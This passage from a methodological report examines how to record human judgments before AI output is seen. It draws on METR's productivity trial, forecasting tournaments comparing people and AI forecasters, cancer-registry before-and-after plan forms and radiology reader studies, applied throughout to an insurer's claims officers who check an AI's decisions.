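Unlike these experiments, METR's trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* asked people how fast they would have worked without AI and then checked the answer. It remains the clearest test of self-report against measurement. The 16 developers listed tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR also asked outside experts to predict the trial's result.

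| Who or what the figure comes from | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed it had taken 80. The measured time was 119 minutes, and even the low end of METR's interval, 102 minutes, is well above what they believed.

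The measured times were also self-reported, since developers logged how long they spent on each task. METR compared these logs with screen recordings. On the tasks where it had both, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings, so the developers could report how long they had worked. They went wrong when they compared that time with how long the same work would have taken the other way. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never observed the other time.

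They may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using the coding tool Cursor after the trial. Others noticed no difference in effort, and METR could not establish whether this explained the result.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% doesn't show how AI affects anyone's speed now. By February 2026, METR thought developers were probably faster with AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it doesn't compare working with AI to working without it.

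Better tools could also change the error in people's estimates. If AI now makes someone three times as fast and they say it makes them twice as fast, they are underestimating the speedup. So subtracting 40 points from a developer's estimate today could make it less accurate.

### A forecast is not a record of performance

The developers' forecasts met the usual conditions for preregistration, because the developers wrote one down for each task before they started work and before they knew whether they could use AI. The forecasts were still wrong by 43 percentage points, slightly more than the estimates the developers gave afterwards. Preregistering a forecast preserves what someone expected, and METR learned what happened only because it also recorded the work.

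An insurer could make the same mistake by asking its officers to predict, in a sealed and dated statement, what share of the AI's wrong refusals they would catch. An answer of "90%" would be a reliable record of an officer's confidence, but not of what the officer would decide. To find out how many wrong refusals the officers catch, the insurer has to give them claims with the AI's answer hidden and record their decisions. Those decisions belong in the human baseline even if some of them are bad.

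Tasks that the developers expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between forecast and actual times was .59 for work without AI and .64 for work with it. METR used the forecasts of time without AI to adjust for differences in task difficulty.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar pattern with small tasks such as arithmetic and correcting a sentence. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. Nearly all of the error was in the forecasts for AI-assisted work, which was predicted to take 43 seconds and took 86. Unaided work was predicted to take 99 seconds and took 94, which was not a statistically significant difference.

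That might encourage an insurer that has no old records and wants to know how long its staff would take without AI. But an accurate group average can hide large individual errors, and these tasks took less than five minutes. Typing the request and reading the reply used up much of the time AI might have saved, and that extra time would matter less on a long job. Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake either. In another study by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than people who had just done them alone to think AI was faster.

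### METR's survey of technical workers

METR still asked people about their productivity after its own trial, surveying 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

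METR expected the answers about value to be lower, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, a huge gain in speed on something the project hardly needed. One of the value questions, how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, was close to what the manager asked the claims officer.

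METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported. In its own field experiment, survey answers differed from the measured gains, and METR knew of no other study that had compared the two for the same people on the same measure. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about this gap, although they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

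The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents were its staff or their contacts.

The survey answers were broadly consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR notes that this is close to what the developers in its trial believed at the time, although the trial measured a slowdown. The survey respondents were different people doing other kinds of work, so they could be right about themselves. But the two groups' estimates may agree because both made the same error.

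### What self-reports can still show

METR nevertheless recommends surveys, for good reasons. They are cheap, they cover many kinds of work, and companies can easily run them on their own staff. Experiments become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay for the extra hours people spend working without it. Surveys can also cover topics that nobody has found another way to study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used employee surveys and about 15 interviews, alongside internal performance data, to examine whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

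For old claims, an officer's account may be all the insurer can get. The officer's beliefs are worth knowing in themselves, since an officer who thinks the AI is nearly always right will probably check it less. Officers can probably also say which claims were difficult and roughly how long they took, especially if they kept notes at the time. Asking a question in the same words each year can show whether beliefs are changing. The answers show a change in performance only if their bias has stayed the same, which is hard to know when the AI keeps changing.

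The insurer can also use self-reports to decide what to test. If several officers say that the AI is too harsh on water damage and that they would have paid more of those claims, the insurer can hide the AI's answer on the next hundred water-damage claims and count how many the officers approve. It shouldn't record the earlier claims as disagreements based on the self-reports.

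## How forecasting tournaments lock predictions

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same future events. An organiser stores each forecast with its date and scores it once the outcome is known, so nobody has to ask the forecasters later what they expected. Because AI systems now enter too, these tournaments are the most developed example of comparing human and AI judgments recorded in advance.

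### From question to result

The organiser starts by writing a question that leaves little to argue about afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who turns out wrong can also say that the event almost happened, or that it still will. A sample question from a forecasting challenge on the website HeroX prevents both excuses: "Will the WHO confirm more than 10 cases of Marburg in 2018?" If the WHO confirms only ten cases in 2018, the answer is no, even if it confirms an eleventh in January 2019.

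Asking a claims officer whether the AI's refusal was "reasonable" leaves as much room for excuses as forecasting that something "might happen." A manager can leave less room by asking a more specific question, such as "Should we pay this claim, given the documents we had on 12 March?"

Each question also has an opening time and a closing time. The closing time keeps out forecasts from people who already know the answer. It is easy to set for an election, but a rocket launch may have no fixed date. In such cases, an older guide from Metaculus, a forecasting website, recommends closing the question retroactively at some point before the launch, so that later forecasts don't count. For an overseer, the question would have to close before they see the AI's answer or learn the outcome.

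Forecasters can usually update their forecasts until the question closes. The organiser keeps the earlier forecasts, and the rules state in advance which ones count. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance for five days and a 90% chance for the next five, and the event happens. A tournament that scores every day, as the HeroX challenge did, counts both numbers, while one that scores only the last forecast counts the 90%. Without a rule, the forecaster could pick the better number afterwards. Comparisons between humans and AI also need to use forecasts made at the same time, because whoever answers later has seen more news.

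All this depends on trusting the organiser's records. Someone who doesn't trust them could ask for a hash commitment, a short code computed from a hidden record and published immediately so that others can later check that the record hasn't changed.

Someone other than the forecaster then decides what happened. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, only the site's administrators can resolve a question, not its author. This rule doesn't remove all ambiguity, though. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, about 9%.

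### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, most tournaments use the Brier score or something based on it:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. A forecast of 0.70 for an event that happens scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If the forecaster later remembers having said 0.85, the score based on that memory is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225, a quarter as large.

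In this example, hindsight bias has moved the forecast halfway to the truth, a shift of 0.5 on the measure used for the officer's repair estimate. A shift of s multiplies the Brier score by (1 − s)². Even the officer's shift of 0.25 would cut the score by 44%, so a modest memory error can make a forecaster look much more accurate.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone believes that an event has probability p but reports f, they should expect a score of

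p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster reports, and it is smallest when f = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 if they report 0.70, and 0.30 if they report 1. If the rule only counted which side of 50% a forecast fell on, reporting 1 instead of 0.70 would not change their expected score.

But the score of a single forecast is weak evidence of skill. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first has an expected score of 0.21 and the second 0.22. Luck affects the score on any one question much more than this difference in skill does. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

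A locked call of "approve" or "refuse" is like a forecast of 1 or 0. Its Brier score is 0 if the call is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average score is the error rate. If officers also recorded how sure they were, the insurer could learn whether they knew which of their calls were doubtful.

### Political experts and the intelligence tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on political and economic events, and published the results in a 2005 book. Because he had the original forecasts, he could compare them with what the experts remembered. In *Everybody's an Expert*, a *New Yorker* review of the book, Menand reports that the experts "routinely misremembered" the probability they had given to an event that later happened. He links this to people's tendency to see the past as inevitable. Because these specialists were recalling their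 own professional judgments, their errors resemble a claims officer's more closely than do the errors of students recalling guesses about Nepal.

Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would cooperate. An insurer may face the same reluctance if its officers think a record of their judgments will be used to rank them.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a much larger test from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited thousands of forecasters and sent probabilities every day to an independent evaluator. The intelligence community chose the questions, on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. The teams could use any method to collect and combine forecasts, and the evaluator compared the teams' Brier scores.

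Tetlock and Barbara Mellers were part of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts and outperformed the average of a control group, who worked alone and without training, by 60%. The project assigned people to conditions at random, so it could estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10% and that working in teams or prediction markets added roughly another 10%.

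The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". They stayed above average the next year, although some experts had predicted that they would fall back because they had merely been lucky. The project could show this because it had every forecast from both years on file. IARPA (2017) announced the public release of millions of forecasts from the tournament's four years, so outsiders can repeat the scoring.

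The most accurate forecasters in this tournament talked to one another, which may be wrong for a human baseline. If an insurer normally has one officer decide each claim, a team of its best officers would set a higher standard than its ordinary process meets.

### Human and AI forecasts on the same questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a tournament for comparing people with AI models. All its questions are about the future, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. They come either from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("market questions") or from regularly updated statistics, such as the monthly number of protests in Niger ("dataset questions").

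In the first round, in July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200. The AI models answered a set of 1,000 that included those 200. Forecasts from people and models were due on the same date. The organisers prepared the questions ten days before that deadline to leave time for the human survey, but planned to give outside AI teams only the last 24 hours.

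The human forecasters could see other people's forecasts. On market questions, the public survey displayed the crowd's latest forecast just above the answer box. For example, people judging whether a politician would blame a lost election on a deepfake could see that the crowd had said 29%. Superforecasters started with a similar survey, and about halfway through their nine days they could also read one another's forecasts and reasons. The procedure did not include showing AI forecasts to either group.

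The superforecasters' median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to the crowd forecasts. If the public had reported its forecasts afterwards, and memory errors had moved each one 11% of the way to the value used for scoring, the superforecasters' lead over the public would have disappeared.

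Claude's score on market questions worsened from 0.107 to 0.133 when it had the same instructions but no crowd forecast, while its score on dataset questions stayed at 0.138. Karger and colleagues did not run the same comparison with people, so the crowd forecast's effect on human scores is unknown.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

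However, the superforecasters' predictions still dated from 2024, and the new AI systems had answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty, but the institute says this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, raises the same problem in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It also quotes a superforecaster's objection that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. The company has an interest in the result, but both objections are sound. An insurer would have the same difficulty if it compared its officers' locked calls from 2024 with the AI's decisions on claims from 2026, because the officers' calls, though accurately recorded, would be about different claims.

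*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entries with the market prices they had been given. Of 527 entries, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. A good score on these questions may therefore show mainly that an entrant stayed close to the market price. Likewise, if the insurer showed the same fraud score to the officer and the AI, they might agree only because both had followed it.

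Metaculus keeps humans and bots further apart. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") had three days to answer each question, and the bots answered the same questions in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' and bots' forecasts from each other, although the Pros could see and discuss one another's. This rules out Pros copying from the tournament's bots, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgments, since a Pro could still consult another AI model.

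Metaculus then compared the median or average forecast of the Pros with that of the ten best bots. It had picked those bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the questions being compared. For an event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season. The last column below translates them into a single example.

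| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for an event the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The result also depends on who is on the team. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

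Other recent results also put the best AI systems about level with the best people. In August, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both people and bots. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the leaderboard is public. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

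### Predicting the results of studies

Researchers can use the same method on their own work. The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe a study that has no results yet and ask other people to predict the results. In a typical survey, they explain the experiment and ask how large the effect will be. They can later compare the predictions with the actual results.

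Recording predictions before a study's results are known answers the common complaint that social science findings were obvious all along. It also makes a study that finds no effect more informative if most experts had predicted a large one. The outside experts METR consulted for its trial of software developers had forecast large time savings, so nobody can easily claim that the field expected the slowdown the trial found.

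Tetlock and colleagues wanted rival camps of psychologists to settle disputes by agreeing on an experiment, stating in advance what each expected, and accepting some loss of reputation if they were wrong. They also suggested that experts should compete with simple statistical models to predict which published findings would replicate.

An insurer could collect predictions from its managers before comparing its officers with the AI. If most managers expected the officers to catch 80% of the AI's wrong refusals and they caught only 30%, the recorded predictions would make it hard to dismiss the result as something people already knew.

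### Where overseers differ from forecasters

Everyone can resolve the Marburg question from the WHO's case count, but many overseers' decisions have no agreed answer to check against. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether a policy covers a slow leak, and unless there is an appeal, nobody decides who is right.

Locked calls are still useful in such cases. The insurer can calculate the disagreement rate, the share of cases in which the officer's independent call differs from the AI's decision, without knowing who was right. But it would need to know the correct answers to calculate a Brier score or an error rate.

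Tournaments have two ways of handling questions without a settled outcome, and neither works well for an insurer. Metaculus annuls them, but an insurer that dropped every claim on which reasonable people could differ would lose many of the cases where human oversight matters most. ForecastBench scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the crowd's current forecast, and the insurer could similarly score the officer and the AI against a panel of senior staff. On ForecastBench, though, the real outcome eventually replaces the crowd's forecast, while the panel's opinion might be the only answer the insurer ever gets. An AI trained on that panel's past decisions would then score well even where the panel was wrong.

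Forecasters also rarely affect what they predict. The number of Marburg cases will be the same whatever probability someone enters. But a decision on a claim, like a decision on bail, determines which outcomes can occur. If the officer locks "approve" but the AI's refusal takes effect, the insurer will never see what would have happened if it had paid.

Conditional forecasts have the same problem. Alexander lists them among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, and gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A tournament can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. If someone gives a 20% chance of a crash after a Democratic victory and a 10% chance otherwise, no single election can show whether the ten-point difference was right.

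## How clinical studies record a doctor's judgment before the result

Medical researchers who want to know what a new test adds face the same problem as the insurer. Once a doctor has seen the result, nobody can observe what the doctor would have done without it. Since the 1970s, researchers have therefore asked doctors for a plan before and after the result arrives. The closest precedent for a compulsory locked call is a US cancer registry that tied payment to this procedure.

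### A plan as a condition of payment

A PET scan shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The usual tracer in cancer care is FDG, a form of sugar that most tumours take up faster than healthy tissue does. By 2005, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, paid for certain uses of PET in nine cancers. *PET/CT is a cost-effective tool against cancer* calls the situation for other cancers a "catch 22", because Medicare wanted evidence before it would pay, but without Medicare there was no practical way to pay for the scans that would produce it.

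CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, got around this by paying for the scans only if doctors supplied data about them. The National Oncologic PET Registry opened in May 2006 to collect the data and charged scanning centres $50 per patient to cover its costs.

*The National Oncologic PET Registry (NOPR)* (Hillner, Liu and colleagues, 2007) describes how a registry collected doctors' plans for patients having PET scans. The scanning centre registered the patient, and the referring doctor filled in a form giving the reason for the scan, the type and stage of the cancer, and what they would do next if PET were not available. The centre had to have this form by midnight on the day of the scan, or Medicare would not pay. After reading the scan report, the doctor filled in a second form with their new plan. The centre had to enter this form within 30 days of the scan and could bill Medicare only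 after doing so.

The doctor filled in the forms, but the centre lost the money if one was missing, so the centre had good reason to make sure they were completed. Each form took about three minutes, according to the information sheet for doctors in the National Oncologic PET Registry's *PET Facility Pre-Registration Form*. Hillner and colleagues report that few doctors were unwilling to take part. By the end of July 2007, 1,596 centres had joined and the registry had complete data on 42,852 scans.

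The National Oncologic PET Registry later added scans with a second tracer, fluoride, which shows whether cancer has spread to bone. On the registry's *Pre-PET Form* for these scans, the doctor chose one of five next steps: observation, more imaging, a biopsy, supportive care, or treatment. Doctors who chose treatment also gave its type and said whether they hoped to cure the patient or only relieve symptoms. The table compares this form with the registry's *Initial Staging Form Post-Scan* (2011), for newly diagnosed patients.

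| Before the scan | After the scan |
|---|---|
| Next step if the scan were not available | Next step "in light of the PET findings" |
| Stage of the cancer, in the doctor's judgment | Stage of the cancer, in the doctor's judgment |
| | Whether the cancer seems more or less extensive than before |
| | Whether the scan let the patient avoid other tests or invasive procedures |

The doctor answers the question about next steps twice for the same patient, giving an independent call before seeing the result and an exposed call after. The answer to the question about avoided tests is a retrospective report, because the doctor already knows the result when saying what would have happened without it. A doctor's claim that the scan spared someone a biopsy is easier to believe if the first form lists a biopsy as the next step.

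The first form was due by midnight, so a doctor could hear about the images in the afternoon and still file a "before" plan that evening. The registry later told doctors, on the fluoride form, to return that form before the scan. Staff could also fill in the form for the doctor, who signed to confirm that it was accurate.

Hillner and colleagues checked samples of the data for consistency. For example, they compared the stages a doctor gave before and after the scan with the doctor's answer about whether the cancer now seemed more extensive. They judged the data's quality reasonable, but some doctors had misunderstood the categories. Some had ticked "diagnosis" when they were checking whether a known cancer had returned, so the team added definitions to the form.

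### How often the plan changed

Hillner, Siegel and colleagues (2008) analysed the first year's data, covering 22,975 scans at 1,178 centres, in *Impact of positron emission tomography/computed tomography and positron emission tomography (PET) alone*. Doctors changed their plans in 36.5% of cases (95% interval 35.9% to 37.2%). They switched from no treatment to treatment in 28.3% of cases and from treatment to no treatment in 8.2%. Their follow-up paper, *Relationship between cancer type and impact of PET and PET/CT*, used 40,863 scans to give results for 18 types of cancer.

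The interval is narrow because there were so many scans, but it accounts only for chance, not for cases missing from the analysis. Researchers could use a case only if both the patient and the doctor consented, and the doctor decided on the second form, after seeing the result. A doctor who regretted the first plan could therefore keep it out of the research, though not out of CMS's records. Both consented in about 86% of cases. The overall rate of changed plans would have been about 31% if no plan had changed in the other 14%, and about 45% if every plan had.

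The rate also depends on what counts as a change. The 36.5% includes only changes from treatment to something else, or the reverse, so a switch from surgery to chemotherapy doesn't count. Where doctors had already planned treatment, the scan led to a major change in its type in 8.7% of cases and in its goal in 5.6%. An insurer would similarly have to decide how to count a case where an officer would have paid half of a claim that the AI refused.

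A more serious problem is that the most common plan without PET was another kind of imaging. After the PET scan, doctors planned treatment for 48% of these patients, and the registry counted each as a changed plan. But a CT scan might have led to the same treatment a week later. The registry's researchers later tried a stricter count for men with prostate cancer who had fluoride scans, assuming that PET made no difference if the doctor had first planned other imaging. The share of changed plans fell from 44–52%, depending on the reason for the scan, to 12–16%.

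The fluoride form also made the comparison less realistic by telling doctors to assume that they couldn't order a conventional bone scan either. That scan was the standard of care for patients with symptoms, according to CMS's *Positron Emission Tomography (NaF-18) to Identify Bone Metastasis of Cancer* (2015), so many of those patients would otherwise have had one. An insurer would make the same mistake if it asked officers to decide claims without the AI or the fraud database they use every day.

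Doctors also knew from the registry's information sheet that their answers would support future requests for Medicare to cover more PET scans. A doctor who wanted wider coverage could write a first plan that was likely to change after the scan. It is hard to know how many did so, if any. Filing a plan before the scan stops the result from influencing it, but the doctor's hopes for the study still can. A claims officer who thinks the comparison will determine whether the AI replaces them has a similar reason to answer strategically.

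Before they had results, the researchers published the rule they would use to judge them. For each type of cancer and reason for scanning, they would set the smallest rate of change that mattered, and recommend coverage only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval was above it. With 200 patients and a 20% rate of change, the lower end is 15.3%, which is above a threshold of 15% but not one of 17%. They left themselves some freedom in setting the thresholds. Hillner and colleagues suggested that 5% might be enough for patients awaiting a liver transplant, while 30% might not be enough if the only change was to a different chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer.

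### How often doctors did what they planned

A doctor who writes a plan on a form does not have to follow it. The registry's researchers could check whether doctors followed their plans, because Medicare keeps records of the treatment it pays for.

In *Intended versus inferred care after PET performed for initial staging*, Hillner, Tosteson and colleagues compared doctors' plans for 4,661 patients with newly diagnosed cancer with the patients' insurance claims. Within 60 days, claims confirmed 79.3% of plans that included drug treatment such as chemotherapy, 64.7% of those that included radiotherapy, and 63.6% of those that included surgery. Agreement was lowest for plans that combined surgery with another treatment, with only 28% of those patients having claims for both. Agreement was lower among 8,460 patients whose doctors had ordered the scan to restage a cancer found earlier. Claims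 within 30 days confirmed 45.6% of plans for surgery alone, and about a quarter of the patients whose doctors had planned only to watch them received treatment.

A third study, Hillner, Hanna and colleagues, in *Intended Versus Inferred Treatment After 18F-Fluoride PET*, covered 9,898 fluoride scans. It allowed 90 days for treatment of lung cancer and 180 days for other cancers, and looked for 60 days without treatment when the plan was not to treat. Agreement varied widely:

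| Patients and plan after the scan | Number | Claims agreed |
|---|---|---|
| New prostate cancer, hormone therapy only | 308 | 86.0% |
| New prostate cancer, radiotherapy | 729 | 84.4% |
| New lung cancer, chemotherapy | 148 | 81.0% |
| New prostate cancer, surgery | 506 | 58.9% |
| New prostate cancer, no treatment | 391 | 40.7% |
| Prostate cancer with suspected first spread to bone and no recent hormone therapy, chemotherapy | 264 | 30.7% |

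Doctors may have answered sincerely in much of the disagreement. Patients can refuse a treatment or become too ill for it. Men with early prostate cancer have several reasonable options, and 36.1% of those whose doctors planned surgery had claims for another treatment instead. Some drug claims were also missing from the data.

Doctors and researchers may sometimes have used the same word differently. Among men scanned for a first spread of cancer to bone whose doctors planned no treatment, the claims matched that plan for 78.6% of those without recent hormone therapy but 44.1% of those who had been receiving it. Hillner and colleagues suggest that many doctors did not count continuing hormone therapy as "treatment".

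All three studies tested the plan that doctors wrote after the scan. Researchers can't test the earlier plan, which is the human baseline, in this way because the doctor acted on what the scan showed. If doctors carry out only 60% to 80% of many types of plan that they intend to follow, their plans for a situation that will never arise are probably no more reliable. Averages may still be useful, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a registry form is weak evidence of what one doctor would have done for one patient.

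CMS ended the registry requirement for FDG scans from 11 June 2013, as its *National Coverage Determination (NCD)* records, but in December 2015 it refused to do the same for fluoride scans. Studies of the registry's fluoride data had reported changes in what doctors intended to do, and CMS wanted confirmation that care had changed, ideally with better results for patients. It said the evidence for FDG had been stronger and had included actual changes in care. The fluoride registry closed in December 2017, shortly after Hillner and colleagues had finished their claims study.

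CMS also seems to have confused the two forms in its analysis of a study of 2,839 scans of patients already in treatment. Before the scan, doctors planned to continue the current therapy in 67.3% of cases and to switch in 24.8%, but CMS presents these figures as the effect of the scan. Doctors actually changed their plans in 40.3% of cases. An insurer could avoid this confusion by labelling every stored decision with what the officer had seen when they made it.

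### The limits of comparing before with after

*The role of before-after studies of therapeutic impact* (Guyatt, Tugwell and colleagues, 1986) set out standards for such studies two decades before the registry opened. Researchers should ask a specific clinical question, include every patient who presents with the problem, measure the test's accuracy, and describe changes in treatment in enough detail to estimate their effect on patients. The payment rule helped the registry include nearly everyone who had a scan under it. But the registry did not measure accuracy, and its questions were broad, covering almost all of cancer care.

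According to Guyatt and colleagues, even a study that meets these standards has two weaknesses. Doctors may not do what they say they will, and a change in treatment may not help the patient. The group recommended before-and-after studies mainly as a first step, with more rigorous research to follow if the results were positive.

Breast MRI changes some patients' treatment but may not help them. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) describes evidence that MRI finds tumours that other imaging misses and that some women have more extensive surgery as a result. In a later randomised trial, adding MRI did not reduce the number of repeat operations. Similarly, if an insurer finds that its officers often change their decisions after seeing the AI's answer, it has learned that the AI influences them, but not whether it improves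 their decisions.

Staub and colleagues also identify a bias in the first plan. A doctor who knows that a scan is coming can revise the plan after seeing the result, so they may write "surgery" with less care than they would if the patient were going to the operating theatre the next day. This could make the scan look more useful than it is, because the plan made without it was hasty. A claims officer who knows that the AI's answer will appear on the next screen may also take less care over their first judgment.

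Time also passes between the two forms. A patient may deteriorate, or another test result may come in, and the registry then records the new plan as an effect of the scan. CMS listed these problems among its reasons for caution, and added that answering the questions once can affect how people answer them again. Later experiments with AI have tested this effect directly.

### Committing to a treatment before a literature search

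Researchers can reduce careless first plans by waiting until the doctor has made a real decision. In *The Impact of Evidence on Physicians’ Inpatient Treatment Decisions*, Lucas, Evans and colleagues (2004) did this at a public hospital in Chicago. They studied whether senior doctors would change a patient's treatment after seeing the best published evidence about it.

Investigators chose 146 patients at random from those admitted under 33 doctors. Each day they asked the doctor whether the treatment decision was final, meaning that no pending test or consultation might change the diagnosis or treatment. Once the doctor said yes, an investigator searched the medical literature by a fixed procedure and delivered the results, without commentary, within about a day. The doctor was interviewed again within 36 hours.

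For 23 of the 130 patients who received treatment for their main problem (18%, 95% interval 12% to 24%), doctors said they had changed that treatment, or would change it, because of the search. The first decision was a treatment the doctor had chosen for a patient in the ward, so it is better evidence of what the doctor would do without the new information than a registry form is.

Lucas and colleagues attributed 23 changes in treatment to the search, relying on the doctors' own accounts of why they had changed their minds. This is a weakness because people often misjudge what influenced them. The doctors also changed treatment for six other patients and said that the search had nothing to do with it, so a plain comparison of before and after would give 29 changes, or 22%. A control group of doctors who committed to a treatment and then received no search would have shown how often treatment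 changes anyway.

Lucas and colleagues thought that any bias would be towards too few changes, since experienced doctors don't readily admit that their first choice was inferior. The bias could also have been towards too many, because the hospital had promoted evidence-based medicine for years and the doctors were answering colleagues who had just done the search for them.

Panels of five other doctors judged whether the changes were improvements by comparing the two treatments without knowing which came first. Lucas and colleagues report that the panels rated the new treatment as good or better in 18 of 23 cases, but the votes printed in the appendix give 22, if the columns are labelled correctly. Any two panel members agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The share of patients whose treatment had strong evidence behind it rose only from 86% to 87%. An insurer that asked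 senior staff to settle disagreements between its officers and the AI might also find that the senior staff disagreed with one another.

### Reading scans with and without AI

Studies of medical AI use several versions of these designs. The versions differ in whether the same person judges the same case with and without the AI, and in whether the judgment made without the AI affects a patient.

| Design | Is there a call without AI on every case? | Does that call affect the patient? | Is there a call with AI on the same case? |
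|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then aided, in one session | Yes | Usually not | Yes, minutes later |
| Separate sessions | Yes | Usually not | Yes, weeks apart |
| Silent trial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Randomised control group | Only in the control group | Yes | No |

In the one-session design, a radiologist reads a scan and records a finding. The AI's answer then appears, and the radiologist either keeps the finding or changes it. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly alone and 86 correctly after seeing the AI's answers. Because both findings are recorded for every scan, the researcher can see whether the AI led the radiologist to correct six errors and make no new ones, or to correct fifteen and make nine. Average scores from two separate groups of radiologists could not show this difference.

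This design has the same weakness as the registry's forms, because the radiologist knows that the first answer isn't final. The radiologist looks at each scan twice, and some of the gain may come from the second look. Researchers can measure that by giving some radiologists a second look without the AI. A radiologist who has committed to a finding may also treat the AI's answer differently from one who sees that answer at the start.

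The design therefore suits an AI that doctors will use as a second opinion, after reaching their own view. In its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies to test a product the way doctors will use it. If doctors will see the AI's marks on the image from the start, they should also see them from the start of the aided reading in the study.

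Researchers can have each radiologist read the same scans in two sessions, once with the AI and once without it. Half of the radiologists start with the AI so that practice or fatigue doesn't favour either condition. A "washout" period between the sessions is intended to let them forget the scans and the AI's answers. The FDA guidance recommends at least four weeks.

Forgetting is useful here because anyone who saw the AI's answer first and still remembers it can't give an independent judgment. People in the memory experiments forgot about a third of their choices within minutes, so four weeks is probably long enough to forget most routine scans, but it may not be enough for a rare or striking one. Similarly, an insurer's officers will probably remember a claim about a collapsed roof for much longer than one about a stolen phone.

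Separate sessions also make it harder to interpret individual cases, because people are inconsistent. Suppose a radiologist would change 10 findings out of 100 on a second reading even without AI. If 14 findings differ between the aided and unaided sessions, the AI may account for only a few of them, and nobody can tell which. A third, unaided reading of some scans would show how often the radiologist changes their own findings without AI.

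In both designs, radiologists usually know they are in a study. They may be more careful than usual because someone is scoring them, or less careful because they know a missed tumour will harm no one. Study sets also often contain a much higher proportion of cases with disease than a clinic would see, which can make radiologists quicker to suspect it. An insurer that gave its officers a test set in which half the refusals were wrong would also have trouble applying the results to ordinary work.

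### Silent trials

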